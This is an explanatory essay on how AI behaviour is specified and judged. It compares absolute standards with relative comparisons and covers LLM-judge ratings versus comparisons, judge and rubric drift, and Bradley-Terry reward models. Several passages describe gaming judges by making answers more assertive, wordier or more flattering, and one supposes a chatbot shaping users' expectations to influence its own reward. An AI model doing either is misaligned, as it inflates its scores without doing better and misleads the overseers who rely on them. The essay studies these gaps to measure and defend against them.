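# Absolute and Relative Reference Points in Specifying What AI Should Do

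## What a reference point is

Developers tell an AI system what to do by writing instructions, rewarding or penalising behaviour during training, and running tests before deciding whether to release the system. All of these methods need a reference point, which is whatever a behaviour is measured against when it is scored, penalised or approved. For example, a test score means little without a pass mark or another system's score to compare it with, and a penalty for damage needs some picture of the undamaged world.

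Some reference points are absolute standards, which are set in advance and do not depend on what other outputs, models or outcomes are available. Others come from a relative comparison, which can show that one thing is better than another but not whether either is good enough. The choice matters because the same behaviour can pass under one kind of reference point and fail under the other.

### One answer, three verdicts

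Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot warns him that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but doesn't mention that taking it with some blood-pressure tablets can also damage the kidneys. A doctor rates the answer 3 out of 7, and the clinic accepts nothing below 5. The doctor then reads a second chatbot's answer, which says the two drugs are fine together for as long as he likes, and prefers the first. Both judgments are correct, because the first answer is below the clinic's minimum but better than the second answer.

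A third verdict comes from comparing the answer with no answer at all, which requires guessing what the man would have done without it. If he would have taken the ibuprofen without thinking about it, the partial warning leaves him better off. If he would have asked a pharmacist, who would have mentioned his kidneys, it leaves him worse off.

Clinicians have given the first two kinds of verdict on a large scale. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed the judgements of more than 700 clinicians, who picked the better of two AI answers without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also rated the answers on several criteria from -2 to +2, where a negative score marks a clinically meaningful failure. The model they preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Google's Gemini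 2.5 Flash. The models did not all answer the same questions, so harder cases may explain some of the gap.

The individual votes are stronger evidence because each comes from one clinician who judged both answers to the same question. Clinicians preferred the answer they rated less harmless in only 4.0% of about 5,000 comparisons. But in 46.0% they rated their preferred answer no higher than the other on harmlessness, and in 19.8% they rated it no higher on any safety criterion. A tie on safety is not a problem when both answers are safe, because the clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one, but two equally dangerous answers can produce the same vote.

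*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the third verdict with a medical benchmark. It uses 100 cases built from real requests that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated thousands of possible actions from 1 to 9. Good advice includes actions rated 7 or above and excludes those rated 3 or below. Depending on the model, following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

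So even the worst of these models did better than inaction, though few hospitals would keep a consultant with the same record. The 37% also needs careful reading, because omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors, and inaction, which omits every needed step, was bound to score badly whenever a patient needed something done. Wu and colleagues themselves ask "compared with what?", and a patient without AI advice usually still has a doctor.

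### Absolute standards and relative comparisons

The same distinction arises in educational testing. In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser described tests that show what a pupil can do "independent of reference to the performance of others". When a test is graded on a curve, by contrast, a pupil can get a better mark for the same paper because the rest of the class did worse. We can tell the two kinds of judgment apart by replacing the competitors and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the ibuprofen case, the rating of 3 would stay the same, but the preference would reverse if the second chatbot mentioned the kidneys.

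Absolute standards also have a weakness: somebody has to decide where the line goes. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argued that in education such lines are nearly always arbitrary. One reading test used two questions to check whether second-graders could recognise the "ir" sound in print. Of those who took it, 56% found the word "firm" and 88% found "girl". The difficulty of meeting a standard such as "eight out of ten correct" would therefore depend on which words the tester happened to choose. Glass concluded that only judgments of "better" and "worse" are defensible, and proposed judging schools by whether their results rise or fall.

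But Glass conceded that judging by improvement still requires someone to decide how much improvement is enough. Glass thought the change worthwhile anyway, because people agree about improvement far more readily than about pass marks. That may well be right for a school district, which can adjust and look again next year. It helps less for the man with the ibuprofen, who needs an answer today that meets some minimum standard, even if the clinic set it roughly. Some designers of comparisons add a minimum standard. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences between AI answers, let annotators declare that neither response is valid when both are too bad for a preference between them to mean anything.

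Ratings and comparisons can also disagree because seeing two things together changes what people notice. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more. The difference between the single-dictionary groups was weak on its own, but the overall reversal was far larger than chance would explain, and it appeared again when students set salaries for job candidates.

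Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge on their own. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. Comparing the dictionaries helped here because the number of entries matters, but a comparison can just as easily draw attention to a feature that shouldn't count.

### How a verdict reaches the system

Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training on judgements like these. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Training changes the policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its actions or outputs. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to each possible response to each prompt.

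In a video game, the reward can be the game's points. There is no formula for scoring a medical answer, so developers collect judgements from people or from other AI systems and train a second model on them. This reward model gives any new output a numerical score. The meaning of the score depends on the judgements behind it, though it may look absolute because it attaches to a single output.

Developers also use large language models (LLMs) directly as judges. They give the model a question with one answer to rate, or with two answers to choose between. An LLM judge takes the doctor's place in the ibuprofen example, cheaply and thousands of times, in both training and testing.

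### Order, size and movement

People often confuse the absolute-relative distinction with the distinction between ordinal and cardinal information. Ordinal information gives only an order, such as which of two answers is better. Cardinal information also includes the size of the difference, but that does not make a judgement absolute.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can be sure of finding the model its developer would most prefer, because the comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose two models answer three prompts. On the first, model A avoids a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. On each of the other two, model B writes slightly better, an improvement worth 0.2 units. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A's improvement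 is worth 100 units and B's total only 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to move from one answer to the other. This measures the size of the difference, but it still judges each answer relative to the other.

That price is cardinal but still relative, because someone might pay a great deal to replace a lethal answer with a merely harmful one. Differences between ratings are also relative, because a pair of answers scored 9 and 7 has the same gap as a pair scored 3 and 1. The level of the scores matters in practice, too. In *AIR* (2025), a study of what makes preference data useful, high-scoring pairs trained better models than low-scoring pairs with similar gaps.

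An absolute standard also doesn't have to be cardinal. A pass mark only sorts answers into two groups, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that a 5 on an ordinary five-point scale is not five times as good as a 1.

Purely ordinal verdicts can also be based on very small differences. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeatedly asked two LLM judges to compare pairs of answers that were deliberately close in quality. The average scores the judges gave the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet the judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts contradicted the verdict the same judge gave most often for that pair. The study covers only 29 tasks and two older models, so the exact rate may not hold for newer judges.

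Both absolute and relative reference points can stay fixed or move. Among relative ones, last year's model stays fixed if it is kept unchanged, while a competitor's newest release changes every few months. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that evaluators who compare every system with a single anchor model have usually treated the anchor as a static default. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes some side-effect penalties that compare the world with how the agent first found it, and others that compare it with the previous moment. An absolute standard can also shift in use if the person or model applying it changes, even when its wording stays the same.

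### Three questions

Any specification, then, invites three questions. What is the reference point? Can it move? And can the system under judgement affect it?

People often leave the reference point unstated. "The new model is safer" might mean safer than a written limit requires, than last year's model, or than having no model at all.

The second question leads to drift, a change in what a score means because the reference point has moved. For example, a company's chatbot might get higher marks this month because the provider of its LLM judge quietly switched to a more lenient version. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell such a change from a change in the chatbot itself. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside a batch of answers that people have already scored, and the current judge re-scores some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the chatbot can't alter those old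 answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed. In the paper's main test, which used a real change of judge version, the method traced the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

A written rubric, meaning a list of criteria for scoring answers, can drift as well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how the meaning of the criteria shifts during training while the text stays the same, partly because a model that is improving produces answers of a kind the rubric's authors never had in front of them. The survey proposes to score one fixed set of answers at the start and again at a later step $t$, and to define the drift as

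$$1 - \mathrm{corr}(s_t, s_0),$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the two sets of scores and corr is their correlation. This catches a scorer who begins to rank the answers differently. It misses one who simply becomes generous: add a point to every score and the correlation is still exactly 1, so the measured drift is zero. Li's gap to human scores would pick that up.

An exploitable gap is a way to improve a score without doing better. One kind involves adding features that sway only a comparison, such as a confident tone that wins votes without correcting anything. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that LLM judges had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers side by side, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately.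 Comparison gave more weight to tone, as it had to the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries. Separate scoring made the gap smaller but did not close it.

The other kind of gap comes from changing the reference point, which is the subject of the third question. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this question. It represents a system's situation as a diagram of causes and effects, then uses the diagram to identify which parts of the situation the system could have an incentive to control. If one of those parts is the mechanism that gives the system its reward, that mechanism needs protection. *Agent Incentives* (2021) extends the concern to the overseer's behaviour.

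Definitions of this sort traditionally depended on whether the system could learn from its training set-up that tampering with its reward increases that reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader and more cautious notion of influence. The medical case suggests why one might want it. A chatbot with no access to its own reward could still answer thousands of patients in the same brisk, certain tone, until they came to expect that tone from a good answer and rated later answers by that standard.

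## Collecting ratings or comparisons as feedback

Annotators and LLM judges can rate answers one at a time, or compare two and pick the better one. Some instructions also let them call the two equal.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers. A small language model wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. An LLM judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored individual answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose between answers in pairs. People did the same for a smaller sample. Comparisons cost more in total because five answers need only five ratings but make ten pairs, and the researchers showed the judge every pair twice, once in each order. They paid $150 for about 24,600 ratings from the judge and $600 for about 46,500 comparisons.

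### The case for each method

The usual complaint about ratings is that people use the scale differently. In Bansal and colleagues' data, human annotators gave the top score of 7 to a large share of the answers, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5%. Training and written criteria don't remove the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), Korean-speaking annotators scored answers from 1 to 5 after a half-hour training session, using a rubric and a sample answer worth 5. Two annotators gave the same answer the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores were more than two points apart in 17.1% of cases.

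Comparisons don't require raters to share a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

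Comparing can also be quicker than scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal work that an AI model had written at three levels of quality, set by instructions about how deep, precise and complete to be. They took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a comparison and 4.7 minutes to score work against a rubric. They preferred the higher-quality version in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used the rubric, that version came out ahead only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance.

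But the better versions were also longer. The researchers then rewrote the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since good legal work often has to cover more exceptions.

### What sways a comparison

Tripathi and colleagues tested how much irrelevant differences between answers can influence a verdict. Their first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and formatting rules that a simple program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the rules, then rewrote it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without breaking any rules. The researchers told the judges to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie.

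Four open models served as judges, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They rated answers from 1 to 7 and compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the two results. Ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although the instructions allowed ties.

The reversal rates mentioned earlier, about 35% for comparisons and 9% for ratings, come from a second experiment on MT-Bench, a public set of conversational questions with answers from six models. No program could check the quality of those answers, so the researchers measured how often each judge changed its first verdict. The three styles worked about equally well, and the large judges resisted them no better than the small ones. The table gives the reversal rates, averaged over the three styles, beside the tie rates from the first experiment.

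| Judge | Reversals, ratings | Reversals, comparisons | Ties, ratings | Ties, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

In a further test, the researchers compared an answer that followed all three formatting rules with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Using either ratings or comparisons, the two large judges identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse answers more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons, mostly where the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed for ratings.

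A developer could exploit comparisons by making a model's answers more assertive. When Tripathi and colleagues did this to the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench, those models climbed far up a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on ratings changed much less.

These judges are now old, but newer ones also respond to presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and citation markers to answers without changing their content. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with the additions 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9% of the time. The experiment used only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether ratings from the same judges would have been less affected.

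### How much of the difference comes from ties

Ratings might look robust partly because they are coarse. Suppose the losing answer is rated 5 and the winner 6, and rewriting the losing answer in a confident tone adds one point. The two answers now tie. Tripathi and colleagues counted a reversal only when the judge came to prefer the rewritten answer, so the 9% would not include this change. In a comparison, where ties are rare, the same rewrite could easily produce a new winner.

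The tie rates in the first experiment are also hard to interpret. Every answer followed all the rules, so a judge had good reason to give both versions a 7, the highest score, and could not rate the assertive one any higher. Tripathi and colleagues also describe each rating as an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Two such averages are rarely exactly equal, so either the scores were already close to whole numbers or they were rounded.

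Other experiments show that tied ratings can hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them in pairs. The model used only about 20 different scores. Its ratings tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while its comparisons tied in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied but the reference scores favoured one answer. The comparisons picked the favoured answer in 78.5% of these pairs, ranging from 66.3% when the gap between reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large.

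Some of the lost detail can be recovered without collecting comparisons. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and most systems keep only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead used the average score, weighted by probability, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and using the averages gave the right answer in 72% of those ties. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35% and 69%.

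Coarse scoring probably explains some of the gap between 9% and 35%, but it can't explain all of the results. A scale that tied everything would have failed when one answer broke a rule, yet the ratings still put the better answer first after the worse one became more assertive. But that test used clear violations, and Landesberg's pairs suggest that ratings do much worse when the real difference is small. Counting how often the rewriting turned a win into a tie would show how much of the apparent robustness comes from the scale.

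### When seeing both answers helps

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, found that language models match human grades much better when they judge two answers together. They collected answers to 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, and native speakers graded the answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local accuracy. Eight models then tried to reproduce the grades, seeing either one answer at a time or both answers to a prompt.

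Showing the judges both answers instead of one raised Macro-F1, which measures how well a judge reproduces each of the five grades, counting every grade equally, by up to 12.4 points. It also raised preference accuracy, which measures how often a judge's grades imply the same win, loss or tie as the human grades, by up to 18 points. Giving the judges three graded examples with a single answer helped less. On average, they scored 5.5 points lower on Macro-F1 and 15.1 points lower on preference accuracy than the judges that saw both answers.

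This is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' results because viewing answers side by side makes small differences visible, including irrelevant ones. In MENLO the small differences often mattered, since tone was one of the qualities the graders were looking for and an odd phrase is easier to spot next to a natural one. In Tripathi and colleagues' first experiment, the instructions made tone irrelevant, and the answers had been built to differ in little besides tone.

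The tasks also differed. MENLO's judges gave each answer its own grade and could grade both the same, so they did not have to choose a winner. The human graders had seen both answers together. Judges that also saw both were therefore grading under the same conditions as the humans whose grades they had to match, which may have added to their advantage.

How much a second answer helps also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the right answer 90.5% of the time when it chose between two, against 88.0% when it rated each alone. Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for judging, did better on MT-Bench with separate ratings, at 81.6% against at best 75.4% for choosing. It reached 80.9% when it scored both answers in one prompt instead of naming a winner. MENLO's smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, also gained from grading two answers together. Asking a weak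 judge to grade both answers therefore looks safer than asking it to name a winner.

### Ratings have biases of their own

Position can bias a judge even when it rates a single answer, because the rubric lists the scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated that order so that each score from 1 to 5 appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma 3 27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%.

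When one prompt asked for several scores, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list also shifted its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5. Xu and colleagues also compared the usual fixed order of scores with an average over rotated orders, and found that the top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias doesn't explain all of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no such bias on average, yet its top choice still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, which suggests that many candidates were nearly tied.

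When people rate an answer on several criteria, their impression of it on one criterion affects their ratings on others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave annotators answers that had been written for a different question. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but no less true, yet the annotators still marked them down for factual errors.

Judges can also disagree about which systems deserve the higher ratings, and asking more questions doesn't help with that. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that as the number of questions grows, the reliability of a single judge's ratings approaches

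$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variation in scores between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variation that arises because different judges favour different systems. With six current judges and ratings from 0 to 5, this limit was 0.798 on MT-Bench, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8, though three other question sets cleared it. With comparisons in both orders, on a smaller group of 11 systems, it was 0.986.

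That is a strong argument for comparisons when the aim is a stable ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because judges that all favour a confident tone would also agree closely.

### When people rate and compare the same answers

Bansal and colleagues checked whether human ratings and comparisons of the same 500 pairs of answers agreed. If one answer was rated 5 and the other 4, for example, they counted that as a preference for the first. The preferences from ratings and comparisons differed for about 59% of pairs.

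Most of that disagreement came from ties. In about 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs, which is still a lot because it is a third of the pairs in which both methods picked a winner.

People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons showed about 63% agreement. Switching methods therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching annotators, and the 59% figure alone makes the conflict between methods look larger than it is.

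Some of the conflict seems to come from the method. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The choice of method also affected later results. Bansal and colleagues used the judge's feedback to build two systems that each picked the best of 64 answers from the same model, one trained on ratings and the other on comparisons. When people evaluated the systems by comparing answers, the comparison-trained system gained 11.2 points over the original model and the rating-trained system gained 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. The difference under ratings is tiny, but the difference under comparisons is large enough that a developer who trains and tests with the same method could overestimate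 the improvement.

### Choices for whoever collects the feedback

The first choice is whether to allow ties. Without them, annotators have to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. Signs of this problem are that a judge prefers one of two answers that differ only in presentation, or changes its pick when asked again. Allowing ties may not be enough, since Tripathi and colleagues' judges hardly ever chose them.

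Stricter instructions to ignore citations can also make judges overlook real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen told judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations and look at the content. Worse answers with citations had won up to 50.5% of their comparisons, and under the strictest instructions they won none. But the judges also began to call ties on pairs where the plain answer gave more complete reasoning, even though two human annotators had both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 cases. The same judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a check that used only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem.

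An organiser can catch both failures by mixing in pairs with a known verdict, some equal and some with a moderate gap. A tie is correct for the equal pairs but loses information for the others. Zhao, Wang and Chen got better results by removing the citations in a separate step before comparing the answers, while recording how well each answer supported its conclusion. This restored the right choice in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a moderate gap.

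A rubric helps most when the judge sees one answer at a time. In MENLO, it added an average of 4.3 points of Macro-F1 for single answers and about 1 point for pairs. A rubric can also miss the differences that matter. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties. Many ties between answers known to differ in quality suggest that the rubric needs other criteria. If reordering the rubric changes the scores, the judge has a position bias. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but averaging scores over random orders helped some judges. Three orders gave those judges about two-thirds of the improvement available from ten.

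Comparisons need to be judged in both orders because an answer's position can affect the verdict. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. One of Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o-mini, mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. A judge that picks the same position when the answers are swapped is showing this bias, and Bansal and colleagues recorded such cases as ties. But swapping does not correct for the influence of style. Tripathi and colleagues had every pair judged in both orders, and changes in style still reversed many verdicts.

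Collecting both ratings and comparisons costs more, but each can supply information the other lacks. Zhao, Lin and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, and used the ratings on which experts agreed most closely to anchor that ranking to the 1-to-5 scale. They turned the comparisons into scores by two methods, whose results differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 without them. The prices that Whitfill and Slocum propose to collect would not supply this kind of anchor.

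Collecting both ratings and comparisons also helps identify problems in the feedback. If two answers get the same rating but annotators prefer one in the comparison, the difference may be small but real, or only stylistic, and someone has to read the answers to find out. If the higher-rated answer loses the comparison, the annotators were probably attending to different things.

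## Turning comparisons into a reward

Training needs a score for every output, including outputs that nobody has compared. Developers therefore use the comparisons they have collected to fit a reward model whose scores agree as closely as possible with people's choices. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula in a few steps. Give each answer a positive strength $p$, and assume that a judge picks answer A over answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

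$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the next step writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

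Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. If one answer's score is higher by 1, its predicted chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%.

To build the reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs one score for a prompt and an answer. For each comparison in the data, the training algorithm works out how likely the model thought the person's actual choice was, and imposes a penalty of

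$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty across all comparisons.

### A score with no zero

Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that the first answer wins 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general proof. Add to every answer's score an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer, and the amount cancels:

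$$(r_A + c(x)) - (r_B + c(x)) = r_A - r_B.$$

Adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine which version of the scores is right. The amount can also differ between prompts.

The reward therefore has no zero that marks an acceptable answer, so a reply about ibuprofen that scores 2 could be good or dangerous. Scores on different prompts also need not be comparable, so an answer that scores 102 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. A trained reward model does output definite numbers, but the comparisons don't determine their level.

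The missing zero doesn't matter for much of training. A system that picks the best of 64 answers to a prompt will pick the same one if all their scores rise by 100. Whitfill and Slocum prove that such shifts also don't change how models rank by average reward over many prompts. If every possible answer to one prompt gains 5 points, every model gains 5 points on that prompt, so their ranking stays the same.

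Multiplying the reward gaps between answers to one prompt by ten makes that prompt count ten times as much when training has to trade it off against others. The gaps must therefore be on a common scale to improve a model across many prompts, although blocking a bad answer requires a zero point instead.

### What a choice leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal comparisons alone, however many are collected, can't always identify the most preferred model, because they don't record how strongly one response is preferred to another. In their medical example, the comparisons give one model one win and the other two, but don't include the values that would reverse that result.

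Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better answer to a request for a birthday message. A hospital and a greeting-card company agree on both verdicts, so they would supply identical comparisons, but the hospital wants model A and the company wants model B. A training method that uses only these comparisons has to produce the same model for both customers, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons between answers to the same prompts doesn't help, because the customers would agree on those too.

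The Bradley-Terry model produces gaps of different sizes, but it infers them from how often people choose one answer over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency can be a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. If the better answer wins 99% of the time in both cases, the model assigns both improvements the same gap of 4.6. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from similar pairs.

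The payments that Whitfill and Slocum propose to collect supply the size of the gap directly. The reward model fits its own gap to the stated amount $w$ by minimising

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is the original answer and $y'$ its replacement. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate payments for every prompt and every pair of answers, this method does find the most preferred model.

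Five labellers named more than 25,000 such payments for conversations from two public datasets. In one example with a high payment (6.34), the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In one with a low payment (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the preferred one was only more formal and informative. The labellers estimated that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6% to 10% longer, which is a small increase if they are right.

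Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, and tested how well each predicted the payments in unseen data. The first model's mean squared error was 56% lower. Some of that advantage may come from the first model having learned how large the payments usually were. The second model had not learned this, so it could have ranked the gaps correctly and still predicted the wrong amounts.

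### Does the extra information help?

Three further experiments tested whether the payments lead to better models. They compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One used the size of each gap and the other only its direction.

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which whole model they preferred. The version with payments favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for choices alone. The two versions disagreed in only 48 cases, but in those the payments led to a right answer 92% of the time and the choices 33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either model was right when the labeller had no preference.)

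In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human labellers and supplied exact gaps. Training on the size of those gaps raised the average reward 50% higher than training on their direction alone, and did better after 2,000 steps than the other version did after 14,000. Because these gaps contained no human error, the result is probably an upper estimate of what payments can add.

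The third experiment used the real payments to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The first five rows of the table show how often each version favoured the answer that people preferred.

| Test | Choices only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
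| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but they did change which ones. The model improved on substance and worsened by more on style, as the theory predicts. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but the increase is 2.1 percentage points, and both models beat GPT-4 less than 6% of the time.

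### How far the argument goes

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no method works for every possible preference, but not how often the available methods will fail. When one model is better on every prompt, or when all the prompts matter about equally, choices alone can be enough. They were enough in most cases of the first experiment, though a preference between models that differ on three prompts is much simpler to identify than one between two chatbots.

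The payments also have weaknesses. Labellers stated amounts without paying them, and people may be freer with imaginary money than with their own. This would matter if they doubled the amounts for safety fixes but not for style, though not if everyone doubled every amount, since the ratios between the gaps would stay the same. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's own spread, to put people on the same scale. This removes differences in how people use money, but it also erases any real differences in how much they care. The labeller pricing the ibuprofen answer is also not the man who will take the tablets.

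Some evidence suggests that developers can manage without this information. Lambert describes a simpler approach that Meta used for its Llama 2 models. If annotators gave the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, the reward model had to put its own scores for the two answers 3 points further apart to get the same penalty as it would without the ratings.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the amount of data grew. This doesn't refute Whitfill and Slocum, because differences between ratings are a cruder measure than payments, but it suggests that strength of preference may matter less when there is more data.

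Repeated comparisons are another possible way around the theorem. The theorem assumes that each record states the true preference without error, but annotators waver. If they waver more when the gap in quality between two answers is small, then asking many people about the same pair would reveal the size of the gap, and 73 wins out of 100 would indicate a gap of 1. This works only if the wavering depends on how much better one answer is, but annotators can also waver because they haven't noticed the difference.

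### How annotators' habits enter the reward

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the first answer. Xing replaces that difference with

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the annotator pays to it, and $\eta$ is a default habit that favours one answer regardless of the gap.

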